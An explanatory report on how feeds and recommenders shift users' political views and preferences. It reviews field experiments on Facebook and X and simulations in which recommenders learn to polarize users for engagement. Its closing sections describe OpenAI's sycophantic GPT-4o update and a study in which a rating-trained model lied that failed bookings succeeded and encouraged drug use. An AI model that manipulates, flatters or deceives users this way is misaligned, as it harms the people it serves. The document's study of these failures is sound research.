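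## Experiments on whether feeds change political attitudes

Researchers test whether feeds change political attitudes, and not just reactions to single tweets, by altering what people see for days or months and then surveying them. Most of these studies measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Respondents usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

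### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics alter the feeds of consenting users. One experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Another reduced the number of reshared posts, and a third reduced the number of posts from sources that shared the user's politics.

The chronological feed changed what people did and saw. According to a summary by a George Washington University institute, IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet their political attitudes did not detectably change, and neither did those of people in the other two experiments, as co-author Andy Guess discussed in an interview, Niskanen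 Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

A 2024 letter in *Science* raised critics' objection that Meta changed its ranking while the study ran. Each experiment compared an altered feed with Meta's default, so a change in the default changes what the result means. If Meta had temporarily made its ranking cleaner, for example, the chronological feed would have looked worse by comparison than in an ordinary month, and a benefit could have gone unnoticed. The null results would then apply only to Facebook's feed as it was in late 2020.

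The experiments also removed the algorithm from people who had already been using it. If it had shaped their views or which accounts they followed, removing it for a while might not undo that. Testing this requires people who have not been using the algorithm, such as some users of X.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, called "For you", and a chronological one, called "Following". That July, for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the time, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the other 24% used the chronological one. The researchers worked without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed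 the final survey.

This design combined two experiments. One measured the effect of switching the algorithm on, using the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. The other measured the effect of switching it off, using the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed. The table gives some of the results at the end.

| | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched to algorithm | Started with algorithm, stayed | Started with algorithm, switched to chronological |
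|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities that were Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction, by 0.11 standard deviations on policy priorities such as immigration and crime, 0.08 on the Trump investigations and 0.12 on the war in Ukraine. Switching it off had no significant effect on these views. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how polarized their feelings about the parties were.

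A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small. If views followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had switched the algorithm on would be more conservative than one who had stayed on the chronological feed about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the feed had no effect. On the Trump question, the difference is five or six people in every hundred, although the confidence interval is about one to ten. A difference of that size could matter in a close election if it carried over to votes, which the experiment did not measure. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change, while Democrats barely moved, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

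### Why switching the algorithm off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. The algorithmic feed had more posts from political activists than the chronological one (27.3% against 21.5%), fewer from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%), and somewhat more conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%).

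People who switched the algorithm on began to follow some of the kinds of accounts it favoured. By the end, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for conservative activists, and there was no significant increase for liberal accounts. These choices carried over to the chronological feed, where the researchers estimate that spending the seven weeks on the algorithm raised conservative accounts' share of posts by 9 percentage points.

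Switching the algorithm off leaves the followed accounts in place, which could also explain Meta's null result. Quitting a platform removes those accounts too, which would help explain why it has sometimes had political effects. For example, people who deactivated Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarized.

The table fits this account. People who switched the algorithm on ended up close to those who had used it all along, and only those who stayed on the chronological feed throughout stand apart. But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the claim that its effects last rests on comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds beforehand. Those who started on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured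 traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it.

Three-quarters of participants were already using the algorithm, so the political effect comes from the minority who had avoided it. The average user may have responded differently to her first weeks with it. The figures may also understate the effect of switching, because the researchers measured effects by the feed they assigned, whether or not people used it. However, about 85% said they had mostly or always complied, and a separate estimate for people who complied was very similar.

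The results also come from a particular period. The experiment ran after Elon Musk bought the platform but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has since changed the weights in its ranking formula.

### Does X's feed still favour conservative posts?

Later evidence suggests that it did at the end of 2024. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on the day of the US presidential election. The language model GPT-4o operated each account as one of 14 characters with a set age, background and political outlook, and read both feeds. The table converts their results into approximate shares of posts.

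| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% |

Chance could explain the small difference for left-leaning posts. The algorithm favoured right-leaning posts about equally for left-wing and right-wing characters, so it was not just showing people views they already held. But the accounts were new, and a language model may not click as a person would.

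X may not have set out to favour conservatives. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues collected in February 2023, using equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning participants. Right-leaning accounts gained the most visibility from the algorithm, but that advantage disappeared once they controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and what kind of verification it had. They attribute the gain to the accounts behaving in ways the ranking rewarded. Musk's attention is an awkward thing to control for, though, since the platform's owner can favour a political side through the accounts he replies to. For readers, the reason matters less than the fact that they saw more right-leaning accounts.

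### Re-ranking hostile posts

Replacing one whole feed with another changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only how many hostile political posts people saw. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 finished the study. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the average feed.

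The extension altered people's feeds for a week, after three days of normal use. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. In the other it added hostile posts, so people saw 23% more of them. The day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both results are barely statistically significant.

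A two-degree shift would move someone who rates the other party 20 out of 100 to 22. The same average could also mean that one person in ten moved by 20 degrees and the rest did not change. Piccardi and colleagues point out that the shift equals about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. But that rise has lasted for decades, and nobody checked whether the two-degree shift lasted beyond the day after the study.

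The feeds also changed people's emotions while they were reading. People with fewer hostile posts in their feeds reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people with more hostile posts reported about 5 points more. In the survey after the study, the groups' reported emotions did not differ significantly.

This result and Gauthier's finding that switching feeds leaves affective polarization unchanged may differ because the two changes remove different amounts of hostile content. Based on the shares that Morosini and colleagues measured, moving from X's algorithmic feed to its chronological one removes only about a quarter of polarizing posts, because people also follow accounts that write them. The gap between a quarter and 91% is large, though the comparison is rough because the two studies defined hostile posts differently and covered different periods.

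### Five other ways to rank a feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five ranking methods, some of them chosen through a competition, with the platforms' own rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for about six months around the 2024 election. The participants were 9,386 people who installed a browser extension and kept it for at least a week. Two of the methods moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved toxic posts down. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth replaced them with ones likely to appeal to both sides. The fifth added stories from credible news outlets.

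On average, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with a new ranking would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person without one about 50.8% of the time. The thermometer gap between the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own party. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure is the change in warmth towards the other party alone. The comparable effect in Stray's study is therefore smaller than 1.5 degrees.

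An effect this small could be a fluke. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and if the rankings had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, at least one would look significant about 40% of the time. All five methods pointed towards less polarization, but this is only limited reassurance because they were all compared with the same control group. The agreement with Piccardi's separate experiment is stronger support.

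The rankings also led people to report slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. So if a platform adopted these rankings, both the effect and the drop in reported experience might be larger.

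### Effects on everyone at once

In all these experiments, a few people's feeds changed while everyone else's stayed the same. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, people would respond to different posts, and their responses would alter what the ranking showed to others. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues recreated this loop on a small scale in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). They showed 1,534 people lists of ten news articles on four contested topics, such as immigration and vaccination. Each person picked an article to read and said whether they would like or share it. Their choice moved that article up the list for later participants.

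In one version, everybody saw the same ranking, and a click counted for 1 whether or not the reader liked the article. In the other, left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers had separate rankings, and a click followed by a like or share counted for 101. In an earlier test, the most left-wing and right-wing readers had liked or shared about half of what they read, compared with 30–40% for other readers. If ten strongly partisan readers click on an article and five like it, it scores 510. If ten moderate readers click on another article and like it at a rate of 35%, it scores 360 on average, so it ranks lower with the same number of readers.

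Under the second version, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist ones. This could happen without any change in their politics, because people tend to click on what is near the top. The researchers assigned readers to rankings at random and measured only clicks, so the experiment shows that a ranking can make an audience look more extreme than another ranking would. A platform would be wrong to treat the clicks as evidence of its users' tastes. The researchers changed personalization and the reward for likes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, though their simulations suggest that personalization did more to separate left from right.

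Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022 and used it to simulate a chronological feed in each month. The simulated feed reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user a month, but increased them in about a third of the months. A one-month experiment on engagement could therefore find an effect in either direction. The simulated feed did consistently spread users' attention over more accounts and make the audiences of different accounts overlap more.

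The simulation did not measure attitudes, and its users can retweet only accounts they retweeted the month before. It therefore leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which is how Gauthier and colleagues think X's algorithm had its lasting effect. Reducing the separation between audiences could make people less hostile, but neither the simulation nor the experiments test this.

### Opinions and values

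Experiments suggest that changing what a feed shows can slightly shift people's opinions on current events and their feelings about the other party within weeks. Removing the algorithm for existing users has generally had much smaller effects. The experiments don't settle whether feeds change what people value, because most of the survey questions concern particular politicians and events.

The question about policy priorities comes closest to measuring values, but a changed answer may reflect new beliefs about facts instead. Suppose two women both rank immigration higher after seven weeks with the algorithm. One has seen many posts about border crossings and now believes, perhaps wrongly, that they have risen sharply. The other believes the same facts as before but has come to care less about the people crossing, so only her values have changed. A researcher could tell the two cases apart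 by giving both women accurate figures and asking again. The first might go back to her old ranking, while the second would probably keep her new one.

Seven weeks is also a short time for values to change. Party loyalty barely moved in Gauthier's experiment, perhaps because it is too firmly held to change so quickly. Small shifts in opinion might add up to something deeper over years of use. The table gives some evidence against this, since people who were already using the algorithm at the start were no more conservative at the end than people who had just spent seven weeks on it. But the two groups were different kinds of people, and both lived in a country where millions of others used the same feed. If the algorithm changes a whole society's politics, comparing users with one another will miss the part of the change they share.

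The researchers did not ask whether people endorsed their new views. Someone who chose to follow an activist may be glad to have found a voice she agrees with, but she chose without knowing which posts the algorithm had favoured. The same problem arises when a feed makes people kinder to their opponents. About three-quarters of Piccardi's participants reported that the extension had not affected their experience on X. Many people would probably welcome feeling less hostile, but some might think their hostility was justified and object to anyone reducing it without telling them. Piccardi's team could have explained the re-ranking in the final survey and asked people which feed they wanted to keep.

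## Simulated recommenders that gain by changing their users

A recommender can raise its score by changing its users, even if nobody designed it to. Whether it gains from this depends on its horizon, the number of future steps over which it adds up engagement. Suppose a system shows a user one video at a time, from topic A or topic B. The probability that she engages with a video from A is always 0.6. For B, it starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 each time she is shown a B video, up to 0.9. The table gives the expected total engagement from showing only one topic.

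| Steps | Only A | Only B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

The first three showings of B produce a total of 0.6 less engagement than showing A would, and the fifth, sixth and seventh make up the difference. A system that maximizes engagement over three steps therefore shows A, and one that maximizes it over ten shows B. The designers asked for engagement in both cases. With the longer horizon, the user becomes interested in a topic she used to pass over, although no one intended that.

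Researchers have studied this mainly in simulations, because there they can decide how users respond and can see preferences that real people keep hidden.

### Short horizons that stop working

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that having a system consider only the next step, an obvious safeguard, can fail even when the goal stays the same. They studied algorithms that change the data they will later receive. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by getting better at predicting clicks or by making its users easier to predict.

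The simplest test was a game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. Steady cooperation earns 0 points a round, and steady defection earns −0.5. A program that considers only the current round should defect, and the programs did so under ordinary training.

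Krueger and his co-authors then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored higher because they benefited from their own earlier moves, so they spread. With large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating. Each program still learned from the current round alone, but selection among them rewarded longer-term results.

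The researchers also simulated a news site. Users became more interested in a topic whenever the top article covered it, and users who disliked the top articles visited less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The audience also changed faster, and typically shrank to a single type of user. This change in audience does not alter what anyone wants, but it can make the site's predictions more accurate by driving away the people it predicts badly.

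Krueger and colleagues built both kinds of drift into the site, so the experiment shows only that the training method amplified them. They also tried to fix the problem by moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the game but not on the news site.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies recommenders designed to optimize over a long horizon. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. The paper defines user tampering as a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions through its suggestions to raise long-term engagement. One can identify it by comparing the recommender with a version trained in a world where recommendations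 don't affect later preferences. If the two would recommend different things in any situation, the recommender is exploiting user tampering.

In the simulation, a program recommended 30 political posts to each user, choosing each one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicked on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

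The program learned to exploit the rule. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not polarize, it followed their existing tastes.

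A crude strategy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, scored about as well as tampering. Yet the program learned the tampering strategy every time the researchers retrained it. The simulation therefore shows that a standard learning method will find a way to gain from changing users if there is one. Because the researchers wrote the polarizing rule themselves, the simulation can't show whether such a way exists on a real platform.

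### Penalizing the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, which supplied the opening section's baseline for measuring preference shifts, also tested a remedy. The researchers trained a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, so that a company could check before launching it. They then rewarded the recommender both for engagement and for showing items that users would have valued under their initial preferences and under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

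The test used simulated users who behaved more predictably when their preferences lay in certain regions, so a recommender could gain by moving their preferences there. The table shows the value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizes the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
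| Optimizes the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimizes the long run, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender had the highest engagement (first column), but it changed users so much that the items they ended up choosing had about zero value by their original preferences. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. The paper calls that loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree. When the researchers trained the recommenders on the model's predictions, as a real company would have to, instead of on the simulated users themselves, the loss was 14%.

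The researchers chose a setting in which the recommender would gain from manipulation, and they had to make assumptions about how people's preferences affect their choices. Random recommendations are also an odd stand-in for life without a recommender, since few people would spend an evening watching random videos. The penalty does not distinguish harmful changes from welcome ones, so it would also discourage a recommender from introducing someone to jazz.

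### Resisting recommendations

Only the platform can impose such a penalty. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) examines what users can do for themselves. In its model, a person's opinion is a number between −1 and 1. When she clicks on a recommendation, her next opinion is a weighted average of the opinion she started with, the opinions of the people around her and the recommended item. When she doesn't click, the item drops out of the average.

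For a person with no social network, her own previous opinion replaces other people's opinions. Suppose her starting opinion is 0, the platform always recommends content at 1, and the weights are 0.2 on her starting opinion, 0.2 on her previous one and 0.6 on the content. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at 0.75. If she then stops clicking, it halves at every step and is soon close to 0.

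A "reactive" user in the model lowers her chance of clicking whenever her opinion has moved too far from where it began. If the recommendations and her neighbours' opinions are far enough from her starting point, she eventually stops clicking. But her neighbours may still click and pass the platform's influence on to her. She also gives up content she would have enjoyed, so the strategy suits only people who care enough about keeping their opinions.

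This picture of resistance is optimistic because the user knows what she originally thought and notices when she has drifted. Someone whose new opinion feels like her own may see nothing to correct. The model also assumes that opinions revert once the content stops. If that were generally true, feeds would cause few preference shifts.

### Whose preferences should count?

Both remedies treat a person's starting preferences as worth protecting, which is not always right. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what an AI system should aim for when it can influence the preferences it is meant to serve. The choice of which preferences count matters only when the ones a person might come to have favour different behaviour. In that case, each of the three most natural ways to choose goes wrong in some cases.

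The system could serve a user's initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then dislikes the life and no longer wants to be a poet, but the assistant keeps pushing him to continue because it still serves his original preference, and he remains unhappy.

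The recommender could instead serve whatever the user prefers at each moment. Recommenders that optimize long-run engagement roughly do this, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. In the paper's example, which has the same structure as the topic B example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first showing scores −100 by his current preferences and converts him, after which every showing scores +100. The total is zero after two showings and positive from the third on, so any horizon longer than two steps favours converting him.

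The last option is to serve the preferences the user ends up with. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied in the end than encouraging good habits, so it reassures her and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up content and approves, but she would have been horrified when she made the request. This option gives a system the most freedom to manipulate users, because their earlier objections no longer count once they have changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues think that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers comes close to this.

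They compare eight rules and find that each either permits troubling influence or forbids nearly everything. Under the most cautious rule, the system may act only if every preference the person could come to have would rate the result at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, it must therefore do nothing. The scores are also not enough to judge whether influence is acceptable. If the system first showed Bob a tedious music lesson that left him loving the piano, the scores could be identical, and most people would want it to go ahead.

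A shorter horizon doesn't avoid the problem, because a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. The researchers are still cautiously hopeful, because people can help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of whose wishes count.

### Do deployed systems do this?

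The simulations show that a recommender could learn to gain from changing its users, but not that any company's recommender has done so. Published ranking formulas such as X's mostly predict reactions to one post at a time, which limits the incentive to change users. However, YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning. Companies also test versions of a ranking and keep the ones that do best. The result with population-based training suggests that this selection alone could favour versions that change users, if the tests run long enough.

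A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps shows that evidence from a real platform is hard to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign that ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the app raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until it had shown the user one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

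The campaign backfired. Late-night use in the treated group was 14.75% higher than in the control group that week, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the ranking boost ended. The increase in total use was about 1% for six weeks and then faded.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender learned which users liked celebrity content. It had rarely shown such content to some users, so it had little evidence of whether they liked it. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender kept showing them better-matched videos after the boost ended. In the topic B example, the user's tastes would never have changed. Her engagement would rise from 0.3 to 0.9 because the system was finding out which B videos she had always liked. The click record would be the same as if her tastes had changed, but a long horizon would benefit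 her.

Several findings support this account. After the campaign, treated users' feeds shifted toward categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content. Users also watched a larger share of what the app recommended in almost every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities, which suggests that recommendations within categories improved. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign did not touch, stayed the same, so users had probably not become more attached to the app as a whole, though Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule this out.

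But the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The mix of categories in the feed barely changed. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos rose from 2.03% to about 2.04% of recommendations, and games, which gained the most, rose from 3.92% to about 4.07%. Most of the lasting effect must then come from better matching within categories. The researchers inferred this better matching from people watching more of what they were shown, but people whose appetite for videos had grown would also do that. The initial effect is also puzzlingly large. The campaign led only about 16% of the treated group to see a reminder they would otherwise have missed. If it worked only through them, one clip of under 30 seconds nearly doubled their late-night use.

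Habit could also explain an effect that was strongest at night and shrank over two months, since someone who stays up late for a week may keep doing so for a while. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed. But if people watch different things at 2 a.m. than at noon, staying up later would itself change the mix of what they watch.

A different experiment could separate these explanations. The platform could stop the recommender from learning for half of the users in each group, starting just before the campaign. If late-night use stayed high even for those users, they would have changed, through either habit or taste. If it stayed high only where the recommender kept learning, the learning would be responsible, although it might still have worked by changing users later. To check for that, researchers could run the fixed-choice test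 from the opening section before the campaign and again two months after it.

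## AI-generated content fitted to one person

The Chinese video app in Luo's experiment could only show its users videos that somebody had already made. A generative model, which produces new text, images or video on request, removes that limit. An app that uses one can make a thousand versions of a clip for one viewer at little cost and record her reaction within seconds. A chatbot can also respond to what she has just said.

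### How good the best candidate gets

Suppose the appeal of videos to one viewer follows a bell curve. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen videos will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Having a thousand times as many candidates therefore increases the best video's distance above average by only about half.

How much she gains from a pick made for her depends on how far her tastes differ from other people's. The appeal of a video to her, A, can be split into a part that everyone shares and a part that is peculiar to her:

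A = √s·C + √(1−s)·P.

Suppose a video's appeal to one viewer is A = √s × C + √(1 − s) × P, where C is the part common to all viewers, P is the part personal to her, and s is the share of the variation in appeal that is common. C and P are independent, and each follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume s is 0.3, which is not a measured figure. The most popular of 1,000 videos has a C of about 3.2, but its P is 0 on average, so its appeal to her averages √0.3 × 3.2, or about 1.8. A system that could pick the video with the highest A would give her about 3.2.

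Real systems fall somewhere in between. If a system predicts C exactly and a share k of the variation in P, its best pick is worth √(s + (1−s)k) times as much as the best pick under perfect prediction of both.

| Share of her personal taste the system can predict | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| All | 3.2 | 4.9 |

Existing feeds already choose for each person from a shared pool of content, as in the left-hand column. AI makes the right-hand column possible. A system that knows nothing about someone's personal taste but has a million candidates does about as well as one that predicts half of that taste but has only 1,000 candidates.

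The values in the right-hand column apply only if the system can tell which of the million videos she would like. Watching them all at forty an evening would take her 68 years. When thousands of people have already watched a video, the system can tell from their reactions how good it is on C. A video made for her alone has no other viewers, so the system has to guess even C, the shared part, from the content. If its guesses correlate at 0.5 with her reactions, the video it ranks highest out of a million new ones is worth 0.5 × 4.9, or about 2.4. She would do slightly better with the old stock of 1,000 and a system that predicts half of her personal taste.

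The benefit of choosing from a million generated videos instead of 1,000 human-made ones also depends on the generated videos being as good and as varied. If they were two standard deviations worse on average, the best of the million would be 2.9 standard deviations above the average human-made video, below the best of the 1,000. The bell curve puts no ceiling on appeal. If appeal were spread evenly between a worst and a best possible video, with the same average and standard deviation, no video could score above 1.73, and the best of a million would be hardly better than the best of 1,000.

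Fast feedback may matter more than a large number of candidates. Suppose a system shows a viewer ten clips, keeps the one she likes best, makes ten variations on it, and repeats. If the variations are on average as good as their parent, with a standard deviation of 0.5, each round adds about 0.8. After five rounds and 50 clips, the best is 3.8 above average, compared with 2.2 for the best of 50 unrelated clips. The cuckoo chick's call may have evolved in the same way, but over generations rather than an evening or two. This calculation also assumes that there is always room for improvement.

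In this arithmetic, her tastes are fixed. She would always have loved a video that scores 4.9, had it existed, just as the birds would have sat on a plaster egg if someone had given them one before Tinbergen did. To find out whether fitted content also changes tastes, researchers have to study what happens to people who use it.

### AI video feeds

Two large companies have built feeds made up entirely of AI-generated video. One is OpenAI, which launched Sora, an app much like TikTok, in September 2025. Downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to about 1.1 million by February, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app, as Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports. Sora became unavailable on April 26, 2026, according to a notice added to OpenAI's launch announcement,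 *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports an effort to bring the app back.

The fall in downloads suggests that the novelty wore off, though downloads measure new users, not the time existing users spend. The closure is also poor evidence that OpenAI found the app too hard to stop using. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive made himself use TikTok to learn from it for Sora, got hooked, spent three hours on it one Saturday and deleted it. According to the headline, OpenAI killed Sora for the same reason, but according to the article's summary, the app used too much computing power. Altman's story is a clear example of a self-control problem, but it concerns TikTok, where people make most of the videos.

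Meta launched its Vibes feed inside the Meta AI app in September 2025. Social Media Today's *Meta's Testing a Standalone AI Video App* describes a later trial of a separate app in Brazil and Mexico. In August 2026, Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* still listed Vibes among Meta's experimental apps. The article focuses on another of these apps, Pocket, a feed of small games that users generate from written prompts.

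On all these apps, users make clips or games that other people scroll through, so the content is AI-generated but still comes from a shared pool. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, plans to go further. He told investors that AI would add another "huge corpus of content" to the pool Meta recommends from, according to Engadget's *Meta will add a 'huge corpus' of AI content*. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he predicted Meta's apps would soon have an AI that understands the user and might generate personalized content for them. That would match the right-hand column of the table, including all its assumptions.

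*How reality turns to slop*, a speculative blog post, argues that such content will also change what people want. It compares AI images to food engineered with salt, fat and sugar, because an image that need not match reality can be cuter or sexier than anything real. The post claims that people who see many such images come to expect more from real faces and events, and that their changed tastes then affect the ratings companies use to train the next model. Its evidence includes a report of patients asking plastic surgeons for an "AI face", and women carrying pink rifles at Iranian parades after AI images of female soldiers had spread online. The post concedes that it is hard to prove that the images caused the parades. It answers the objection that artists and propagandists have always probed for what the public will accept by arguing that AI makes the probing far more thorough. But more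 thorough probing may only reveal people's existing tastes sooner, rather than change them.

### Assistants trained on approval

A chatbot comes closer than a video feed to making content for one person, because it writes each reply for a single conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, report that companion services such as Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI have together gathered hundreds of millions of users. In their survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Of those users, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an AI designed for companionship. The training of general assistants therefore affects more people than the design of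 companion apps.

In training, companies score a model's replies and adjust the model to produce more of the kind that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these scores. The update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

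The update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check. It thought users' ratings had probably made the shift worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. The model's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

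Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released the model. A food developer who relies on a single tasting makes a similar mistake. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. The company also promised to treat flattery as a reason to block a launch.

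The account comes from the company that made the mistake, and it contains no figures on how much users' behaviour changed. It shows that people approved of flattery over a short trial, but not that a few days of it made them want more.

Ratings were only one part of GPT-4o's training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used ratings as the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

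Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful behavior. In one setting, the tool for booking users' trips failed. Users tended to give the model lower ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, the model acted as a therapist and learned to encourage drug use or theft when users wanted that encouragement.

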